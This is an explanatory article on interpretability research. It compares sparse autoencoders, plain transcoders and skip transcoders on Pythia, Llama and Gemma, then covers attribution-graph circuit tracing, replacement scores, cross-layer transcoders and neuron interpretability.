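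The plain transcoder was easier to explain than the SAE, but it degraded the model's predictions slightly more. Only the skip transcoder outperformed the SAE on both measures, so the claim that transcoders are better than SAEs without a trade-off depends on the skip path.

The plain transcoder has a harder task than the SAE. An SAE's input already contains everything it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to imitate the calculation that produced the output. The paper's appendix shows the effect in six layers of Pythia 160M:

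| Layer | Variance explained: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Cross-entropy increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 80.7% | 85.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 75.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 81.0% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
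| 10 | 86.5% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The skip transcoder was best on both measures in every layer, and the plain transcoder never beat the SAE on either. The skip transcoder increased cross-entropy by 0.4 percentage points less than the SAE did in layers 4 and 6, but by only 0.1 points less in layers 2 and 10. The figures in the main comparison match the layers where the skip path helped most.

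An increase of about 1% matters. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a skip transcoder with $k = 32$ on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. With the transcoder in place of the MLP, the model predicted text about as well as a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With the MLP's output set to zero, it was similar to a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Removing a whole MLP from this model therefore does only moderate damage, so differences of a few tenths of a percent are a meaningful part of the possible range. These equivalents are rough, because the loss on the test passages didn't fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

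### Results on larger models

The appendix compares only SAEs and skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. These are the averages over the layers tested, with Pythia 160M included for comparison:

| Model | Layers tested | Variance explained: SAE | Skip transcoder | Cross-entropy increase: SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 85.5% | 89.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
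| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 70.4% | 81.8% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 19.0% | 73.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The skip transcoder explained more variance than the SAE at every layer of both larger models. In Llama, it increased cross-entropy less than the SAE at five layers and tied with it at the other three.

The size of the cross-entropy gap in Llama is uncertain because the measurements are coarse. Every figure for an individual Llama layer is 1.0%, 1.5% or 2.0%, and the Gemma figures are also multiples of about 0.5%. Storing a loss close to 3 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would produce steps of this size. If that is the cause, the typical gap in Llama, half a percentage point, is a single rounding step. The variance figures are not this coarse.

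The absence of plain transcoders for Llama and Gemma matters more, because moving from an SAE to a skip transcoder changes the dictionary's input and also adds a linear path. On Pythia 160M, where a plain transcoder separates the two effects, the whole improvement in reconstruction comes from the linear path. The same may be true in Llama and Gemma, but these figures are not enough to tell.

The Gemma SAEs look like a weak baseline. They explained only 17–22% of the variance, compared with 58–93% in Llama and 76–99% in Pythia 160M. Training may have gone badly, perhaps because settings that worked for the other models didn't suit Gemma. Much of the variance in Gemma's MLP outputs may also have little effect on its predictions. That would explain how an SAE could miss 83% of the variance and still increase the cross-entropy by only 1.1%, but not why the skip transcoder captured 67–82% of the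 same variance.

The Gemma results are weak evidence of how a good SAE would perform. The Pythia 160M results are more convincing because the SAEs there reconstructed the MLP outputs reasonably well, but their latents still got much lower explanation scores than those of the skip transcoders.

### Tests beyond explanation scores

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also ran parts of SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. One is sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known property of a text, such as its topic or sentiment. The results were mixed:

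| Model | Layers where the skip transcoder did better | Layers where the SAE did better |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 3 |

The table leaves out one Llama layer and one Gemma layer that each have only one score. Most differences were under five points. In Gemma, the SAEs were ahead by 0.9, 4.0 and 3.7 points, even though they explained little of the variance. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations poorly and still keep the information needed to classify texts.

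Another test measures absorption, which happens when a general latent stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent represents the same information. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might be active on "sand" and "sister" but not on "snake", because a separate latent for snakes also represents the first letter. Someone reading the general latent's explanation would expect it to be active on all three words.

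The absorption scores are too noisy to rank SAEs against skip transcoders. In Llama's layer 0, absorption was 81% for the SAE and 5% for the skip transcoder. In layer 14, it was 0.1% for the SAE and 52% for the skip transcoder. Many scores have error margins of around 20 points. Across all three models, the SAE had less absorption at 11 of the 18 layers. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose say they didn't expect transcoders to do better on this test.

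Compared with sparse autoencoders, both kinds of transcoder had fewer latents that were active on a large share of tokens and more that were active very rarely. The researchers considered this a good trade-off because methods exist for removing rare latents but not for controlling very frequent ones.

The difference could affect how to read an average explanation score. If every latent counts equally, a dictionary with thousands of rare and specific latents can get a high average even if the few latents active on most tokens make no sense. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), a later study of skip transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, reports fuzzing scores both with and without weighting by how often each latent activates. Adding weighted scores to the comparison with SAEs would be useful because they better reflect how interpretable the active latents are on a typical token.

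Higher scores also don't mean that the explanations are complete. Paulo and Belrose tested this by replacing the encoder of their skip transcoder with explanations. For each of the 32,768 latents, they gave Llama 3 8B Instruct the explanation and a passage, and had it predict from 0 to 10 how active the latent would be on the last token. They adjusted the predictions so that each latent had a realistic distribution of activations, then passed the 32 highest to the decoder. The model that the transcoder was trained on then predicted text about as badly as if its MLP had output zeros.

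False positives were the main problem. Even if the predictions had been right for 99% of inactive latents, they would still have marked about 330 as active by mistake, ten times the number that are really active. They were right for only around 80%, which would give over 6,500 false positives. Predictions for an SAE on the residual stream were similarly poor. The higher fuzzing scores of transcoders therefore show only that their explanations are better for telling which of a few marked passages fit a description. Neither kind of dictionary had explanations good enough to replace its latents.

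### Is an SAE on MLP outputs the right rival?

Many SAEs, including EleutherAI's for Llama 3 8B, work on the residual stream, but the January 2025 comparison used SAEs on MLP outputs. This makes sense for comparing reconstruction, because the SAEs and skip transcoders then have the same target, but it is less clearly the right choice for comparing explanations.

An explanation score depends on when a latent activates, which the encoder alone determines. A transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, while the encoder of an SAE trained on MLP outputs takes the output. The input may be easier to describe because it contains everything earlier layers have computed about the text, whereas the output contains only what that MLP adds to the residual stream, which might be a small correction or a push toward certain next words.

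Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem in their blind comparison by using an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs. The result was much closer, with the transcoder ahead by only three latents out of 50. Of the latents with clear patterns, 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 from the transcoder, so the transcoder's latents may have been somewhat more informative. But the raters saw only the strongest activations, so the test could have missed a difference that fuzzing would detect.

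Results from the residual stream suggest that the choice of hookpoint may not explain the whole gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median fuzzing score of EleutherAI's residual-stream SAEs was only two points above that of its MLP SAEs. If the difference is similarly small in Pythia, moving the SAE would close only a fraction of the 11-point gap. This evidence is indirect because it combines results from different models and values of $k$. A direct test would be to train an SAE on the inputs of the same Pythia MLPs, with the same $k$ and training text, and score it with Delphi.

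Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose have a partial answer for people who want to work on the residual stream. A skip transcoder can be converted into a residual-stream transcoder by adding the identity matrix $I$ to the skip path:

$$x + f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2$$

The result predicts the residual stream after the MLP from the residual stream before it, with no further training. (Pythia and Llama normalize the vector before the MLP reads it, so in practice the original vector has to be added separately. In Pythia, the same goes for the output of the attention heads.)

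This conversion lets transcoders replace residual-stream SAEs for some purposes, such as following the model's computation from one layer to the next. But their latents aren't equivalent to an SAE's, because they still describe only what the MLP adds. The identity matrix carries the existing contents of the residual stream forward without describing them. Listing the concepts present at layer 20 would still require an SAE there.

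### What the linear path may hide

The skip path is also the most contentious part of the design. TopK forces the transcoder to express its output with a few latents, but the skip path lets it express any linear part of the output without them. If an MLP always turns a direction for "French" into a direction for "Romance language", the skip matrix can do this without any latent showing it. A transcoder could then have excellent reconstruction and very readable latents because the skip path handles the difficult part of the computation.

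A linear path's response to two conditions together is always the sum of its responses to each, so it can't represent a rule such as "only if the text is French and about law". The latents still have to represent such rules. The fuzzing scores suggest that the latents didn't become less interpretable, since the skip transcoder scored as well as the plain one on Pythia 160M.

The path is also easier to analyse than the MLP it partly replaces. If an earlier latent $i$ influences a later latent $j$ through the skip path of a transcoder in between, its contribution is

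$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j} \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\big)$$

ignoring normalization. Only the first factor depends on the text, so the skip path preserves the main advantage of transcoders, connections that researchers can read from the weights.

Singular value decomposition can break the skip matrix into a sum of simple maps, each from one input direction to one output direction. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose cite Millidge and Black, who found such decompositions of a transformer's own weight matrices highly interpretable. This is a reasonable approach, but Pythia 160M could need as many as 768 of these maps, and they would not be sparse like latents because all of them act on every token.

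The variance explained with the latents switched off would be a good measure of how much the skip path hides. If $W_{\text{skip}}$ alone explained 70% of the variance in an MLP's output and the full transcoder explained 85%, the latents would describe a rather small part of what the MLP does. Anyone with the released weights can run this check.

### Later tests of transcoders and SAEs

The strongest independent support for transcoders comes from a five-layer language model that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained on simple children's stories in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule keeps only eight active on each token. The neurons turned out to be easy to interpret, so a dictionary trained on one of these MLPs can be checked against the MLP's real components.

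They trained a transcoder and an SAE on the output of the same MLP, each with 8,192 latents and $k = 8$. For each neuron, they then found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream:

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Average similarity to the true vectors (1 is a perfect match) | 0.709 | 0.465 |

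The transcoder recovered the real components much better. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because an SAE can reconstruct outputs well using directions unrelated to how the model computed them. A transcoder also has to capture the relationship between inputs and outputs, which rules out many of those solutions.

The transcoder had the same structure as the MLP it was imitating and could in principle have copied it exactly, which is a possible objection to the comparison. But the transcoder also scored higher than the SAE with $k$ set to 4 or 16, and with two other sparsity methods, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. With $k = 4$, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE. The test also favoured the SAE in one respect, because every output was a sum of eight fixed vectors, as SAEs assume.

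The result also fits the rank argument. These transcoders had no skip path but still reconstructed the output better than the SAE, unlike the plain transcoders for Pythia 160M. Only eight neurons are active at a time, so the MLP's output varies in at most eight directions, and eight latents are enough. An ordinary MLP has far more active neurons. This is also the main reason for caution, because it may not have a small set of true components for a dictionary to find.

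Other comparisons suggest that plain transcoders usually reconstruct MLP outputs about as well as SAEs do. Dunefsky and colleagues found them equal or better on GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. They used an L1 penalty instead of TopK. They also tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that transcoders were comparable to or modestly better than SAEs with the same architecture on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model, at three depths and for both image and text. The transcoders' small deficit on Pythia 160M therefore isn't a general rule.

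Evidence on the skip path itself is less consistent. Oldfield and colleagues trained plain and skip transcoders on GPT-2, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and compared them with their own design, the Mixture of Decoders. It replaces latents that have fixed output directions with tens of thousands of "experts" that each apply a full linear transformation. It preserved the models' predictions better than skip transcoders did at every level of sparsity tested, although the skip transcoders had slightly more parameters. It was about as good as the transcoders on tests of whether single units could recognise known concepts.

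One of the experts usually learned a basic transformation that applied to all tokens, which Oldfield and colleagues compare to a skip path. This similarity between two different architectures suggests that MLPs have a common component that sparse latents represent inefficiently. Their results also show that a single linear path only partly fixes the rank limit. In their design, however, an expert's output depends on thousands of dense hidden units as well as on how active the expert is, so its effects are harder to trace than those of a latent with one fixed direction.

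A more direct challenge comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), by Shabalin, who also co-wrote the January 2025 study, and Piotrowski. They built sparse versions of MLPs by keeping only the most active neurons and correcting the output with a learned linear map. Adding a skip path to these versions increased the variance explained but didn't bring the model's predictions any closer to the original's. Some of what a skip path reconstructs may therefore make no difference to the model's behaviour.

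This doesn't contradict the Pythia 160M result, where the skip path cut the cross-entropy increase from 1.23% to 0.73%. The neuron-based versions already had a correction trained partly to match the original predictions, so there may have been little left for the skip path to improve. Still, it makes better variance explained weak evidence for a skip path, and the coarse cross-entropy figures for Llama should be measured more precisely.

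Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that transcoders get higher interpretability scores than SAEs, but they suggest that SAEs on MLP outputs may be more promising for tracing circuits, the task researchers originally developed transcoders for. They propose this as future work and didn't test it in their main experiments.

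## Skip transcoders in circuit tracing

A dictionary can have good explanation scores and still be poor for tracing how a model gets from a prompt to the next word. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip transcoders had little or no advantage for circuit tracing on GPT-2 small and a modest one on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, the interpretability company Goodfire and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

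### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method that most of this work follows. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. The software builds the graph in four steps:

1. It runs the model on the prompt and records the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) and the factors that normalize each vector. Both stay fixed from then on.
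2. It replaces every MLP with a transcoder. No transcoder reconstructs its MLP perfectly, so the software adds the missing part back as a fixed vector, called an error node. With the errors included, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
3. It computes the direct effect of every token, active latent and error node on each later latent and on the output.
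4. It prunes the graph by removing nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

Fixing the attention patterns and normalization makes the third step exact. Along with the MLPs, they are the nonlinear parts of the model, so everything that remains between two latents is linear. The direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path between the two, including paths through attention heads. The effects on a latent add up to its value before the activation function. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so tracing stops whenever it reaches one.

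Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The default settings typically remove 90% of nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one prompt about an acronym, the defaults left 55 nodes and the mildest setting left 236.

The finished graph is a hypothesis because the transcoders may compute the same output differently from the original MLPs. Researchers test it by changing latents and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

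### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example is a prompt whose answer is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could identify the state first.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) traced how Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model gave Austin a probability of 44%. The graph had a group of Texas latents between "Dallas" and the output, which suggests that the model worked out the state. But the joint study also found direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

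Hanna and colleagues then traced a similar prompt about Oakland and found latents for California. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas latents' activations by −4 and raised the California latents to ten times their original values. Sacramento became the most likely answer, at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%.

Lin (2025) suppressed each step separately in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing the Texas latents changed the model's answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing the latents for "capital" changed it to Texas. These results are good evidence that the latents play the roles shown in the graph, though changes this large don't show how much each latent normally contributes.

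### The replacement score

The more of a graph's influence comes from error nodes, the less it explains. The replacement score measures this. To calculate it, researchers take the size of every connection, ignoring its sign, and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. If $\bar{A}$ is the matrix of rescaled connections, the total influence over paths of every length is

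$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. A much simplified Dallas graph, with made-up numbers, might look like this:

| Node | Input from "Dallas" | Input from latents | Input from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas latent | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
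| "Say Austin" latent | 0 | 0.8 (Texas) | 0.2 |
| Output "Austin" | 0.2 | 0.6 ("say Austin") | 0.2 |

The direct path from "Dallas" contributes 0.2, and the path through both latents contributes $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.36$. The replacement score is therefore 0.56, and the other 0.44 comes from errors.

A second measure, completeness, is more lenient because it uses only each node's immediate inputs and gives influential nodes more weight. Every node in this example gets at least 75% of its input from something other than an error, so completeness is just under 0.8. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path.

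### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP, as the skip transcoders in EleutherAI's January 2025 study do. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'}$$

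where $z_{\ell'}$ holds the latents that read from layer $\ell'$.

CLTs shorten the paths in graphs. On an analogy between capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the CLT used Copenhagen latents only in the first layer. The average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

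Shorter paths leave fewer chances for errors to enter. On another example prompt, completeness was nearly the same for the CLT (0.80) and the per-layer transcoders (0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length could account for most of that gap, since raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives similar values ($0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$). This is only suggestive, because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

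One drawback of CLTs is their size. For a 16-layer model such as Llama 3.2 1B, a CLT needs 136 decoders, while per-layer transcoders need 16. With 32,768 latents per layer, the CLT would have about 10 billion weights and the per-layer transcoders about 2 billion. CLTs can also hide real steps. If the model actually strengthens its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, a graph that shows this happening entirely in the first layer misrepresents how the model works.

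### The joint study

A skip transcoder might offer some of the benefits of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with less compute. Its linear path passes on what earlier latents wrote to the residual stream, so those latents indirectly contribute to later MLP outputs, much as they would in a CLT. In their January 2025 paper, Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for finding circuits but didn't test this.

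The joint study used skip transcoders in circuit tracing as part of a comparison of eleven transcoder designs that four teams shared. For GPT-2 small, the teams trained each dictionary on 100 million tokens and measured replacement scores on 260 selected prompts. GPT-2 produces unusually large activations on the first token of any text, so they put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and left the marker out of the graph.

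They also kept the number of weights roughly equal. The per-layer transcoders had 131,072 latents per layer and about 2.4 billion weights, while the CLTs had 32,768 latents per layer and about 2.3 billion weights. CLTs generally had better replacement scores at the same number of active latents, but per-layer transcoders weren't dramatically worse. The choice between TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU mattered less.

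Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain per-layer transcoders with the same number of active latents, $k$, as in EleutherAI's earlier tests. But the skip transcoders' replacement scores were generally slightly worse, except when $k$ was very small. That exception fits the rank argument for skip transcoders, since a linear path should help most when $k$ is small.

The skip path did help one other design on GPT-2, the incremental CLT, which saves memory by making latents share the weights that write to each layer. Adding a skip path improved it from about as good as per-layer transcoders to about as good as a full CLT. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating why.

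On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders did better overall than plain per-layer ones but worse than CLTs. In both models, a skip transcoder had a lower replacement score than a plain one with the same reconstruction error, but in Llama the skip path apparently reduced the error enough to make up for this.

These results count against the January 2025 expectation for GPT-2 and give it limited support for Llama. Two of the January paper's three authors, Shabalin and Paulo, also worked on the joint study, so the disappointing results are unlikely to be due to implementers who were unsympathetic to the method. The short training is a better reason for caution, since the January study used about 80 times as many tokens and the ranking could change with longer training.

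### How better reconstruction can give a worse graph

Lindsey and colleagues think skip paths may carry errors forward from earlier layers. The skip path applies to the whole vector entering the MLP, including whatever earlier transcoders failed to reconstruct. Everything the skip path contributes to reproducing the MLP's output lowers reconstruction error, but only the part that traces back to the prompt through latents raises the replacement score.

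For example, suppose a plain transcoder's latents account for 80% of the influence from an MLP and the transcoder's own error accounts for 20%. If 75% of the latents' influence traces back to the prompt, the traceable share is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$. Suppose that with a skip path, the latents account for 60%, the skip path for 30% and the error for 10%. If 75% of the latents' influence still traces back to the prompt but only 40% of the skip path's does, the traceable share is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.57$. The traceable share is slightly lower even though the error has halved.

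In this example, the skip path has to be less traceable than the latents. That is plausible because each latent responds to one direction, often one that earlier latents write to, while the skip path can use every direction, including those that earlier transcoders reconstruct badly. The joint study doesn't test this directly, but one could do so by removing the earlier transcoders' errors from the skip path's input and measuring how much the later latents change.

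Fine-tuning also improved the imitation of the model without improving the graph. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 skip transcoder to match the original model's predictions when all the MLPs were replaced at once. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The end-to-end options in EleutherAI's sparsify library therefore may not produce better circuits.

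A later test was more favourable to skip paths. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders and CLTs for Google's Gemma 3 models with and without skip paths. They generated attribution graphs for the instruction-tuned 1B model on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". Both transcoders and CLTs needed fewer latents to account for a given share of total influence when they had a skip path.

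| Test | Model | Measure | Effect of the skip path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Replacement score, 260 prompts | Usually slightly worse |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Replacement score | Some improvement, but less than from a CLT |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | Latents needed for a given share of influence, one prompt | Improvement for transcoders and CLTs |

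The Gemma result doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-2 one, because a graph can be compact, with most of its influence in a few latents, and still depend heavily on errors. The Gemma result also comes from a single prompt, which isn't enough to tell how often a skip path helps.

### EleutherAI's tools and circuit-tracer

Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open library for making attribution graphs, in May 2025. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote it in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Lindsey and Ameisen as mentors. EleutherAI independently wrote Attribute, which does much the same thing and supports CLTs. Hanna and colleagues describe Attribute as contemporaneous work. EleutherAI also made a graph for Gelu-4L, a small four-layer model. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives it as an example of a graph uploaded to Neuronpedia.

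Circuit-tracer doesn't train transcoders, but it can use transcoders trained with any library once a user converts them to its format. It worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters in 2025, and people can run it on Neuronpedia without writing code. Circuit-tracer's developers publish transcoders under the Hugging Face account mntss, including per-layer ReLU transcoders and a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B. The account also hosts the CLT used in the Dallas experiment, which has 2.5 million latents.

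The 2026 package page for *circuit-tracer* lists no ready-made sets from EleutherAI by name. The package added support for TopK per-layer transcoders only in April 2026, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Before then, EleutherAI's TopK transcoders would have needed extra code. The existing CLT is probably a better starting point than a skip transcoder for tracing circuits in Llama 3.2 1B, unless memory is limited.

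EleutherAI's clt-training handles training, which circuit-tracer leaves out. It is a version of sparsify that trains CLTs with TopK, designed for groups with few GPUs. Like sparsify, it computes activations as it needs them. It can calculate the gradients for one layer before computing the next layer's activations, which saves memory but prevents it from shuffling tokens. The joint study found that training without shuffling was less stable but had little effect on the final result.

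The library also reduces communication between GPUs. Each GPU computes some of the latents and sends only the active ones to the others. Each GPU then reconstructs a few entries of every output vector, so the GPUs don't have to exchange and add up full-length reconstructions. In a test with four A40 GPUs and 524,288 latents, this used 47.8% of their theoretical computing capacity, compared with 40% when the decoder was split by latent. Replacing TopK with GroupMax, one of sparsify's experimental options, raised the figure to 65.3%. According to the joint study, a more efficient approach is possible.

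Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for their CLT library, *CLT-Forge*, which stores activations and compresses them to save space. They argue that storing activations is faster when training uses each one several times. For 300 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B, compression reduced storage from about 20 TB to 4 TB. They trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. EleutherAI's approach still makes sense for people who have neither the storage nor a reason to reuse the same text.

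### What the graphs miss

Transcoders can break up geometric structure in a model's activations. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show separate latents for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues say transcoder training preserves information but not geometry, so a graph can describe each sum accurately without showing the general method.

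Each graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Goodfire's graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" had a latent that was active only for years ending in a number close to 11. A researcher would need graphs of prompts with many different years to learn how GPT-2 generally handles the task.

Fixing the attention patterns also means the graph can't explain why the model attends to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt". The graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph likewise failed to show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

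Some graphs consist mostly of error nodes. For example, when a prompt with scrambled spelling asked for malware, tracing back from the model's refusal led almost immediately to error nodes.

Even a graph with few errors can mispredict what happens when someone changes a latent. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Short sections of a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

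### Developments since the joint study

The biggest change in 2026 came from OpenMOSS, a research group that extended the method with sparse latents for attention as well as MLPs. In April, Neuronpedia began generating graphs with both kinds of latents for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs show which pairs of latents made the model attend from one position to another, which the "Aunt Sally" graph does not show.

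Progress on combining prompts has been more limited. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to automatically group latents by how they activate across related prompts. The Neuronpedia replacement score it uses counts only influence through these groups, so it isn't comparable with the replacement scores in the joint study.

Researchers have also used circuit tracing to study more than next-token predictions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses CLTs to trace the score of a linear probe, a simple detector for a concept in the residual stream, which the joint study had listed as an open question. *DifFRACT* applies transcoder graphs to image generators and tests them by trying to change an object's default colour. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, latents chosen from the graph worked better than latents that were merely active at the same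 time, but the changes still destroyed a third of the objects.

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They tried training for the score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they still train for low reconstruction error. However, the skip transcoders in the joint study showed that lower error doesn't always mean a better graph.

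## Checks against neurons, random weights and repeated training

A latent with a good explanation may reflect something the model learned or a simple pattern in the text that almost any method would find. Researchers have tested this by scoring a model's own neurons and by training SAEs on networks with random weights. EleutherAI has also retrained SAEs from new starting weights to see how many of the same latents reappeared.

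### SAE latents and the most active neurons

Paulo and colleagues ran neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B through Delphi in the same way as SAE latents. Neurons are rarely exactly zero, so they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 (or 256) most active on a token. The median scores were:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE latents (MLP output) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
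| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The gap between latents and neurons is wide, especially in Llama. On fuzzing, the 25th-percentile score for Llama MLP latents (0.69) was higher than the 75th-percentile score for the top-32 neurons (0.62).

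Part of the latents' advantage over neurons could come from being active about a tenth as often, because a short sentence can more easily describe something rarer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP, so with 32 active at a time, the average neuron is active on one token in 448. The SAE has 262,144 latents and fewer than 60 active at a time, so the average latent is active on fewer than one token in 4,000.

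But rare activation alone doesn't make a latent easy to describe. The untrained SAE in the last row has 131,072 random directions and keeps the 50 largest values, so its latents activate about as rarely as those of the trained Gemma SAEs. The untrained SAE's latents scored hardly better than chance. Training an SAE therefore finds directions that are easier to describe than random ones.

The comparison shows that Delphi can describe latents much better than it can describe neurons. Neurons may still have good descriptions that Delphi didn't find, because all the explanations came from a single prompt to Llama 3.1 70B.

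### The 2026 case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire and earlier started the OpenAI project that Delphi's method comes from. That project found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

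A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In Llama, Qwen and most other recent models, the activation is a product of two terms:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The second term can be negative, so a neuron can have a large positive or negative activation $a$. The neuron adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. A neuron may look incoherent when one description has to cover both signs, even if each sign has a clear meaning.

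Cammarata also disputes that superposition is the reason for polysemantic neurons. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts appear to have started out detecting one thing. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and would look unrelated without this history.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata describes the estimate as a rough guide and warns against treating it as precise.

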